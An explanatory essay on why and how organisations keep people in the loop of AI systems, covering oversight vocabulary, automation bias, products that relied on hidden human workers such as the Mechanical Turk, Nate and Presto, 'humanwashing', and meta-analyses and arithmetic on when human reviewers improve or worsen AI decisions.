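# Keeping Humans in the Loop of AI Systems for Performance, Accountability or Tradition

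## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who has to act before an automated system can complete a decision. Software at a bank may flag a payment as fraud, but a clerk has to block it. Organisations keep people in such positions in medicine, transport, public administration and war, and governments often want them there. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found repeated calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. The people in these positions do very different jobs. Some correct errors, some sign for results they could not have changed, and some are there because customers and colleagues expect someone to be.

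### Where the loop comes from

The term "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. A controller measures the state of something, compares it with the desired state and acts to shrink the difference. Then it measures again, because its action has changed the state. A thermostat controls a heater this way. A driver whose car is drifting towards the kerb does the same by noticing the drift, judging the correction, turning the wheel and looking again.

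DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop* that a 1965 review for NASA divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with "a human in the loop". *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a NASA-sponsored tutorial, treated the person as one element of a control system. Its examples include car steering and the manual control of a spacecraft.

The car needed a driver to steer it. An AI system can often sense, decide and act by itself, so keeping a person involved has become a choice that somebody has to justify.

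### In, on and out of the loop

Take an insurer whose AI sorts incoming claims into "pay", "refuse" and "investigate". The insurer can place its staff in three ways.

- **Human in the loop.** The AI attaches a recommendation to each claim, and nothing happens until a claims handler has acted on it. The handler is a reviewer: someone who checks an AI output and may accept, change or reject it.
- **Human on the loop.** The AI pays and refuses claims by itself. A handler watches the decisions on a screen and can step in to stop one.
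- **Human out of the loop.** The AI's decision takes effect before anyone can step in. A customer may still complain and get a person to reopen the file, but that repairs a result after the fact.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, make the same distinctions and stress that they concern the relationship between person and machine, not the machine's intelligence. A toaster and a landmine both work with the human out of the loop once someone has activated them. The sophistication of the insurer's model therefore does not determine whether the insurer's staff are in the loop.

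This vocabulary has two difficulties. First, whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the example of a lift. If the task is moving the cabin up and down, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Likewise, a manager who lets the AI pay any claim under €500 takes part in running the claims department but is out of the loop for each of those claims. Second, usage varies. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as "in" the loop, including people whom others would place "on" it.

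The terms also set no standard for what the person does. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that a human counts as in the loop whether or not they are paying attention. Suppose each handler at the insurer receives 500 claims in an eight-hour day. The handler then has just under a minute to review each claim, including photographs and policy wording, but is still formally in the loop. DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to drop the terms and ask about "meaningful human control" instead. That seems to go further than the objection requires. The terms describe where a person sits in the process well enough, as long as nobody takes them to describe what the person can do.

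### Three families of reasons

The reasons for keeping a person in the loop fall into three groups. Performance means the results are better with the person there. Accountability means someone can explain the outcome and answer for it. Tradition covers custom, public acceptance and the protection of jobs. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, list nine more specific roles, which fit roughly into the three groups as follows.

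| Family | Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Corrective | To put right errors, bias and poor fit to the individual case | A doctor sets aside a risk score that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
| Performance | Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive |
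| Performance | Friction | To slow the system down | A trader has to approve each trade that a high-speed algorithm proposes |
| Performance | Interface | To help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's figures and explains what the software returns |
| Accountability | Justificatory | To give reasons | An official tells a prisoner why the answer on parole was no |
| Accountability | Dignitary | To show respect for the person affected | A judge decides the sentence even where an algorithm predicts reoffending better |
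| Accountability | Accountability (in the narrow sense) | To carry legal or moral responsibility | A doctor who consults diagnostic software keeps the final decision and the liability |
| Tradition | Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk | An official signs every output, read or unread |
| Tradition | "Warm body" | To keep a job | A driver stays in the cab of a truck that can drive itself |

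One person often fills several of these roles at once. The dignitary role is hard to classify. Some of its defenders hold that a decision by a fellow human is inherently more humane. Others value the person for making things like a hearing or an appeal possible, and that argument belongs under accountability. Readers unpersuaded by the first view will probably consider it tradition.

The experience of Michigan's unemployment agency supports keeping a human in the loop to correct errors. Without human involvement, its MIDAS software flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds when no reply came. A later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong. The error rate was 44% when a human reviewer had taken part. The gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups of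 cases, and 44% is still a high error rate.

A human kept in the loop for accountability can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure of a system over which they had little control. The captain of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was in this position after the ship collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli notes that nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system has faced any known consequences.

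People seldom give tradition as their reason for keeping a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals with an interest in keeping their jobs tend to argue that the machine needs someone to correct its errors. Protecting jobs and correcting errors often coincide. But building a better machine could also reduce errors, and people whose real concern is employment will not welcome that solution. Protecting jobs also does not always benefit the people affected by the decision. For example, a rule that protects doctors' jobs leaves patients worse off if the doctors' presence leads to more injuries.

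### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The performance roles all depend on a person who can still do the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines this ability. The paper was about process plants and flight decks, where designers considered human operators unreliable and automated as much as they could. Operators were left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

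Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators learn how the plant behaves only by acting and seeing what follows, and they recall that knowledge less well when they seldom use it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The operator also needs a feel for the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no such time. Something has probably gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

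Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having the operator write a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

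Bainbridge's most serious irony is that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree.

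The proposed remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Designers could have the computer make decisions in a way, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even where that is less efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

The argument rests more on reasoning about skill and attention than on measured outcomes, and only part of it applies to office work. Unlike a pilot, a claims handler can usually put a file aside and think. But the part about skill applies fully. If the AI settles the claims for cracked windscreens, the handler is left with cases like the suspicious warehouse fire, and a handler who joined after the AI arrived never learned from those simple claims what an ordinary one looks like. A later review, *The ironies of automation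 still going strong at 30*, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Automation bias

A reviewer who has the skill to find an error may still not look for it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues quote the standard psychological definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

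The bias is more likely with a good system than with a bad one. If the insurer's AI has been right 200 times in a row, a handler with other work to do has good reason to skim the next file, and each skimmed file that causes no trouble reinforces the habit. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". Reviewers also sometimes override correct outputs because they trust the machine too little or themselves too much. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore only replace one kind of mistake with another.

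### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The handler needs the claim file as well as the AI's verdict.
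- **Causal power.** The person can change the outcome. A button that does nothing, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, does not count.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A handler whose bonus depends on the number of files closed may not.

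All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Office routine also affects them. For instance, a handler who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful refusal stand.

The first three conditions are also the ones Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, so on their account effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This ties the performance reason to the accountability reason, because a reviewer who lacks the facts or the power to act can neither prevent the harm nor fairly take the blame for it. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The study also suggests that knowledge and causal influence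 may matter less where the purpose of oversight is better performance. That is hard to reconcile with the corrective role, since a reviewer with neither cannot correct anything.

Crootof and colleagues more usefully distinguish humans in the loop by their role. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify a decision needs insight into it but not the power to alter it, and someone who is there to absorb liability only needs to be present.

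*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the same researchers, turns the four conditions into something an organisation could build. It returns to the engineers' loop and describes oversight as a cycle in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Epistemic access becomes three questions about monitoring: whether the relevant signs are available, whether the overseers notice them and whether they interpret them correctly. Causal power becomes two questions about intervention: whether the overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether a workable action exists in the time available.

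The framework also divides the work among several people. At the insurer, a handler would override a wrong refusal in real time. A technical team would review a month of decisions, find that the AI refuses too many flood claims and retrain it. A compliance officer would enforce the legal and contractual rules. This improves on a lone reviewer, who sees one file at a time and has little chance of spotting a pattern. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. However, these exercises only described oversight and do not show that the template reduces harm.

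### The puzzle of the equally good machine

Companies usually justify keeping a human in the loop on grounds of performance. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, reported technology leaders' assurances that humans will always be in the loop, and pointed out that this idea assumes people make better decisions than AI, which is not always true. When the AI performs as well alone, a reviewer adds cost and delay and may change right answers to wrong ones. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change by mistake.

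Keeping a person in the loop can improve performance even when the person and the machine are equally accurate on average, if they make mistakes on different cases or if conditions change so that the machine's past record no longer predicts its accuracy. Whether the two do better together has to be tested. A reviewer kept for accountability need not improve the average result, but must have been able to change the result in the case at hand. Otherwise, the institution has only arranged for someone to blame. If the reason is tradition, it may be enough for a person to be present. Customers may refuse to deal with an insurer that has no human claims handlers, and in 1983 Bainbridge gave public refusal of high-risk systems "with no human component" as a reason why people would stay. An insurer that keeps its handlers for this reason need not pretend that they catch errors, but it must take into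 account the claims they get wrong.

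## The Mechanical Turk and AI products that relied on hidden workers

In some products, a hidden person does the work because the machine cannot. Their makers have no choice about keeping a person involved, unlike an insurer whose AI can settle claims alone. The best-known example is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented to Empress Maria Theresa's court in Vienna in 1770. A strong chess player sat inside it and chose every move. The machine won most of its games, and its opponents included Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon.

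### How the chess automaton worked

The Mechanical Turk was a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes, seated at a cabinet with a chessboard on top. The cabinet was about 107 cm long, 61 cm deep and 76 cm high. Before each game, Kempelen opened its doors to show the audience the inside. The left side seemed to be full of clockwork, and the right side held a cushion and some brass parts. When he also opened the back doors, spectators could see straight through.

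The clockwork and the drawer that held the chess pieces extended only a third of the way back into the cabinet. The hidden player sat on a sliding seat and moved away from whichever doors Kempelen was opening. As the seat slid, dummy machinery moved into the space it left.

Once the doors were shut, the player worked by candlelight. Each chess piece had a magnet in its base, which attracted a small magnet hanging under its square, so the player could see from below which piece had moved and where. The player then moved a pointer over a second board inside the cabinet, and levers made the Turk's arm follow the same path above. Tubes carried the candle smoke out through the Turk's turban, and candelabra near the board disguised it.

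Kempelen also encouraged wrong theories, and he chose the tests the audience could use to check their many explanations. He invited spectators to hold magnets against the cabinet, which ruled out the suspicion that he was steering the figure with a magnet from outside. During play he often peered into a small wooden box, as if it controlled something.

Some sceptics did better by studying the machine's behaviour. Robert Willis, later an engineer, pointed out in 1821 that the number of moves the Turk made did not depend on how far the presenter had wound the clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a real chess machine would play perfectly, but the Turk sometimes made mistakes. He was right that a person controlled it, but his reason was bad, since real chess programs lost to people for decades.

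In 1827, the showman Johann Mälzel owned the Turk and was touring the United States with it. On a hot day in Baltimore that year, William Schlumberger, the player hidden inside, felt faint and climbed out of the cabinet. Two boys on a nearby roof saw him, and the *Baltimore Gazette* put the story on its front page. The report did little damage to Mälzel's business, and a respected Washington newspaper dismissed it as his own publicity stunt. The son of the Turk's last private owner published the first full explanation of its secret in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

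### Amazon's marketplace for small tasks

In 2005 Amazon opened Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small pieces of human work. It had first built the system for its own catalogue, because people were better than software at spotting when two product pages showed the same item. Customers post tasks like this and pay workers for each answer, often a few cents. A customer's software can send out tasks and collect answers much as it would call another program, so someone using the finished product may think a computer did everything. Amazon alluded to the hidden human work in its slogan for the service, "artificial artificial intelligence".

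Unlike Kempelen, Amazon told its customers that people did the work. The workers carry out a step that the software cannot. They are not reviewers, since they usually have no AI output to check. In 2024, the electronics site Hackaday cited reports that the average worker earned about $2 an hour, which helps explain why a company might use people for a step it would rather automate.

### People hidden behind the product: Nate and Presto

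If US prosecutors are right, the closest modern parallel to the Turk is Nate, a shopping app that Albert Saniger founded in about 2018. When a user found a pair of trainers on any shop's website and pressed "buy" in the app, AI would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app was fully automated except for a few difficult cases. It also accuses him of restricting access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and telling employees that the data was a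 trade secret.

*The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes further allegations, including that Nate gave investors' orders priority so that the app would seem to work smoothly. After a June 2022 news article questioned Nate's use of AI, Saniger allegedly replied that the company relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain unusual purchases. In that account, the contractors assisted a working system, but if the allegations are true, they did the work that Nate attributed to its AI.

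MLex (2025) reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* that Saniger pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has also brought a civil case. In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, and the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel expects the prosecution to be the first real test in court of fraud claims about a company's use of AI, because earlier cases ended in settlements or a guilty plea.

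One of those settlements involved Presto, which sells AI that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology used software to turn the customer's speech into text. An agent, usually in the Philippines or India, had to read the text and enter every order. Software then read a confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed an agent to enter about 70% of orders.

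Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order-taking and that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. The 95% figure covered only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by an agent abroad could still count as needing none. Presto's executives knew about the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy without disclosing that people processed all the orders. Presto settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but did not fine it, given its poor finances.

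The product has survived. Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would run the business as a private company, Presto Phoenix. In April 2026, Customer Experience Dive reported that the ice-cream chain Dairy Queen would extend its trial of the system to at least 25 franchisees, and that Presto hoped eventually to reach nearly all of the chain's 3,000 drive-throughs in the United States and Canada. According to *Dairy Queen to Expand AI Ordering Technology*, by the convenience-store association NACS, Presto puts the accuracy of its order-taking at about 90%. That figure does not measure how many orders the system completes without a human agent.

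The same caution applies to comparisons between restaurant chains. *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*, published by The Next Web, reported that mystery shoppers found employees stepping in on 3% of AI-taken orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. A manager can use these figures to see how often the AI interrupts the kitchen, but they may leave out help from workers in another country, which a shopper in a car cannot detect.

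### People who openly fill the gaps

A company can also admit that its AI is unfinished, have people do what it can't, and use records of their work to improve it. Facebook did this in 2015 with M, an assistant that booked restaurants and bought gifts through its Messenger app. Facebook said at launch that people trained and supervised M. Hackaday groups M with scams, which seems unfair given that announcement, but its figures show how the approach can fail. M handled only 30% of requests without human help, and Facebook closed it in 2018. The people were supposed to teach the software to replace them, but it never learned enough to do so for open-ended requests.

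Makers of home robots are now trying something similar with physical work. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. When NEO cannot do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely with a virtual-reality headset. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before the launch and found that a remote operator controlled everything it did. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. 1X was open about the remote operation and said it needed data from real homes to make the robot more independent.

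Moving the operator out of the machine is an old idea. Mephisto, a chess automaton first exhibited in 1878 by a London maker of artificial limbs, was controlled by a player in another room through mechanical and electrical links. A remotely operated home robot creates a new problem because the operator can see into the customer's home. The customer therefore needs to know when an operator is connected, even if the chores are done equally well either way. Driverless taxis also have remote helpers, but they mostly assist vehicles that can already drive themselves.

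Amazon's Just Walk Out is harder to classify. In shops with this technology, cameras and shelf sensors record what customers pick up, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 Amazon said it would remove the system from its US grocery stores. News coverage repeated an earlier report by The Information, a technology news site, that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Many articles concluded that workers in India had been watching shoppers and writing their bills. Hackaday even wrote that Amazon had revealed the 70% figure.

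Amazon in fact disputed it. Amazon replied that its employees label shopping data to improve the system and do not watch live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the technology's inventors, gave a fuller answer in an interview with Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. Kumar described two kinds of human work:

- **Labelling.** Employees go through recordings and mark who took what, so that the software can learn from them. Amazon labelled a large share of early sales in its big grocery stores, though Kumar thought that 700 in 1,000 sounded high.
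- **Checking receipts.** When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a person may verify the sale before the customer gets a receipt. People also check a small sample to measure accuracy. Kumar said that this affected a small share of receipts but would not give the number.

An employee who verifies a doubtful receipt is in the loop for that sale, but one who labels the recording a week later is not, because the customer has already paid. If the 700 sales were mostly labelling, the figure shows that Amazon was training its software intensively, but it is little evidence of whether the software could bill customers alone. Settling that question would require the share of receipts that people corrected before Amazon sent them, which Amazon has not published.

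Later events don't settle the question either. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores, but by then more than 360 shops owned by other companies used Just Walk Out, up from about 140 in April 2024. That expansion would be expensive if people still had to review most sales, so it counts somewhat in Amazon's favour. Kumar had given other reasons for the retreat from grocery stores, saying that customers on a big weekly shop wanted to see a running total and that the system's cost rose with the floor area it had to cover.

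### The Turk reversed

Sometimes the deception runs the other way, and an institution presents a person as the decision-maker when a machine does the work. Suppose the insurer promises on its website that "a member of our team decides every claim", but the team member accepts whatever the AI recommends. The customer is as mistaken about who makes the decisions as Kempelen's audience, who thought they were watching a machine.

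Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Humanwashing* by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without telling them what the human does. Institutions may also have a legal motive for humanwashing, because some rules apply only to decisions made without human involvement. The paper suggests asking whether the person helps train the system or make its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have on those decisions, and whether there is evidence of that effect. Wilson and colleagues consider humanwashing likely when the person is meant to help make decisions but has no evident effect on them.

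The question about training is especially useful. Amazon's labellers help the software learn, but their work doesn't count as oversight of individual sales. Saniger's alleged reply about Nate blurred this distinction by using the same phrase for labelling data and completing purchases.

The test for humanwashing is less reliable when the machine is good. Suppose the insurer's AI is right about 990 of every 1,000 claims. A perfect reviewer would change only ten decisions, and so would look much like a reviewer who never opened a file. To tell them apart, the insurer could add claims with known errors to the pile and measure the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. A person whose role is to explain refusals need not change any results either, and this is humanwashing only if the insurer claims that the person made the decision.

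The reversed Turk also doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. A programmer can gradually end up in the same position by approving a coding agent's requests out of habit. *Humanwashing* makes an argument about language and regulation but does not measure how common the practice is.

### What the Turk explains and where the comparison fails

The comparison is most useful for explaining why companies hide their workers. Presto could have sold its service honestly as order-taking by a call centre with good speech recognition. But a call centre has to hire more people as orders grow, whereas software that works alone can take many more orders at little extra cost. Investors will therefore pay more for a company that seems to have such software. Mälzel's business also depended on human labour, which would worry these investors. When Schlumberger died of yellow fever in Cuba in 1838, Mälzel had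 nobody to operate the Turk.

Hidden workers also let a company launch before its software is ready and hope to finish it later. In messages from January 2022, Presto executives planned to switch to the company's own technology only once its human helpers had made it about as fast and accurate as their supplier's. Outsiders may be unable to tell for a while whether such a company is making progress. Willis's method from 1821 is still a good way to find out. An investor can ask how many hours of human work go into 1,000 orders, wherever the workers sit, and whether that number is falling, instead of asking to see the machine.

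The comparison fails when people use it to judge human review of a competent system. Presto's early software needed people, but that is not evidence that people improve software that works. The Turk could not have made a sensible move without Schlumberger, whereas the insurer's AI would still get 990 of 1,000 claims right without a reviewer. If the people who typed in Presto's orders had stopped paying attention, somebody would have noticed because the orders would have stopped, but a claims reviewer can stop paying attention for weeks before anyone finds an error. Bainbridge's warnings about monitoring and the research on automation bias therefore apply much more to the reviewer than to the hidden operator.

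A high rate of review also doesn't show that a machine is incapable. If people had checked 700 of 1,000 Just Walk Out sales before billing, and the software had made mistakes in 50 of the 1,000, at least 650 of the checks would have confirmed a correct receipt. Amazon might still have wanted those checks, for example to measure the software's accuracy.

Hidden and displayed people also create different problems of accountability. Hackaday gives the example of a remote order-taker who gains access to a customer's credit card details. If the details are stolen, the customer does not know this worker exists, and the restaurant's manager may not either. Telling customers about the worker would do much to solve that problem. It would do little for the insurer's displayed decision-maker, whose name is already on the refusal and who would still be in a moral crumple zone.

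## Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together

An insurer that wants to know whether its claims handlers improve on a competent AI can run an experiment that compares how well the handlers alone, the AI alone, and the two together do on the same set of claims. Many published experiments don't test the AI alone, so the insurer can use them to judge whether the AI would help its handlers, but not whether the AI would do better with the handlers than by itself.

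### Augmentation, synergy and Hedges' g

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. Suppose the handlers settle 80% of test claims correctly, the AI settles 90%, and handlers who see the AI's recommendations settle 86%. The AI has augmented the handlers, but there is no synergy, and the insurer would make fewer mistakes by letting the AI work alone. Augmentation is still the right measure where the law or safety concerns rule out full automation.

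Experiments score performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks out of ten. To pool them, researchers convert each comparison into an effect size. A common one is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average of people with AI − average of the comparison group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If handlers average 80 points on a test when working alone and 85 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5, which is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average handler with AI scores higher than about 69% of handlers without it. A negative g means the combination did worse than the comparison group.

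### The earlier finding: better than people, worse than the best

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

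The average combines two opposite results. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this clearly because it used the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. Working alone, people scored 55% on the hotel reviews. With the AI's help they scored 69%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help.

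Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. They did not test this explanation directly, but it makes sense, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed. It also weakens the usual argument for human reviewers, because an organisation has most reason to automate a task when the AI does it better than the staff, and that is when staff were most likely to make the AI's results worse.

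The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the type of task. It was negative when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could easily be zero. A possible reason is that two writers can each contribute something to a report, whereas a person and an AI that both decide the same claim can only agree or overrule each other. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference.

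### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments only classified things or made predictions. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

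The update also looked for features of the experiments that went with better results:

- **Division of labour.** Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This held for both augmentation and synergy.
- **Explanations.** People gained more from AI that explained its answers, unlike in the 2024 analysis. The researchers reported this link for augmentation but not for synergy.
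- **Relative strength.** People gained more from AI that was better than they were, mainly in tasks that involved a decision.

The finding on division of labour is the most useful to an organisation because it suggests an alternative to having a person check everything. The insurer's AI could compare repair invoices with typical prices while a handler phones the customer about how the accident happened, and neither would have to overrule the other on the part it does better. But the evidence is still weak, because the researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so some links may be due to chance. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers call these results exploratory and want controlled experiments to check them.

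The main estimates also have limits. The synergy figure is based on 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most extreme results. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, a pattern that can arise when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Finally, using the better of two measured scores as the baseline slightly overstates it, because luck partly determines which score is higher, so some of the apparent loss may not be real.

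AI agents did most of the work on the update, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different company checked further samples and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it reviewed. The update included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models older than those now available. If newer models are stronger relative to the people who use them, the 2024 results suggest that synergy will become harder to achieve.

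### When a reviewer reduces errors

A little arithmetic explains why a reviewer can improve one system and damage another. Three numbers matter:

- **e** is the machine's error rate.
- **c** is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- **f** is the false override rate, the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

After the review, two kinds of error remain. The reviewer has missed some of the machine's errors, which make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and has introduced new ones, which make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

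e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is smaller than e. Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives (1 − e)f < ec, which means that the new errors must be fewer than the corrected ones. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

e > f ÷ (c + f)

Suppose the insurer's handlers catch half of the AI's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct decisions. The break-even point is an AI error rate of 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims, rounded to whole claims.

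| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Review by handlers cuts the error rate of one AI from 10% to 6.8%, but equally careful review by the same handlers raises the error rate of a more accurate AI from 2% to about 3%.

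If the AI is wrong on 1% of claims, even a handler who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. The insurer can avoid this problem by sending handlers only the doubtful claims. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 claims in 1,000 but can pick out 100 doubtful claims that contain 15 of those errors. Its error rate on the doubtful claims is 15%, well above the break-even point. Handlers who review only those would correct seven or eight errors and introduce about two, leaving roughly 14 across all 1,000 claims, compared with 30 if they reviewed every claim. This works only if the AI is good at identifying the claims it is likely to get wrong.

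The formula treats c and f as fixed, but in practice they vary. A more suspicious reviewer usually catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. A reviewer who accepts everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, and so adds cost without changing accuracy. The catch rate may also fall as the machine improves and learned carelessness sets in.

### When some errors cost more than others

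Counting errors assumes that they are all equally bad. In medicine, missing a disease is often much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. If the errors that a reviewer corrects cost A each on average, and the errors that the reviewer introduces cost B, the break-even point becomes:

e > fB ÷ (cA + fB)

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from radiologists' treatment recommendations that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed disease. For a reviewer with the same catch rate and false override rate as before, who corrects only missed diseases and introduces only false alarms, that ratio lowers the break-even point from 3.8% to about 2%. If the reviewer's own mistakes were instead twice as bad as the machine's, the break-even point would rise to 7.4%.

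A larger difference in harm between missed diseases and false alarms can reverse the answer. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed disease does 10. An AI that misses 20 diseases in 1,000 cases then does 200 units of harm. The reviewer finds ten of them and adds about 20 false alarms, which reduces the harm to about 120 units even though the number of errors rises from 20 to about 30. A hospital would be right to keep this reviewer and to ignore a study that reported only overall accuracy.

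The reviewer's time also costs about $10 per patient, according to Agarwal and colleagues, or $10,000 for 1,000 cases. In the example, review reduces harm by 80 units, so it pays for itself only if a false alarm costs more than about $125 and a missed disease more than $1,250.

### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

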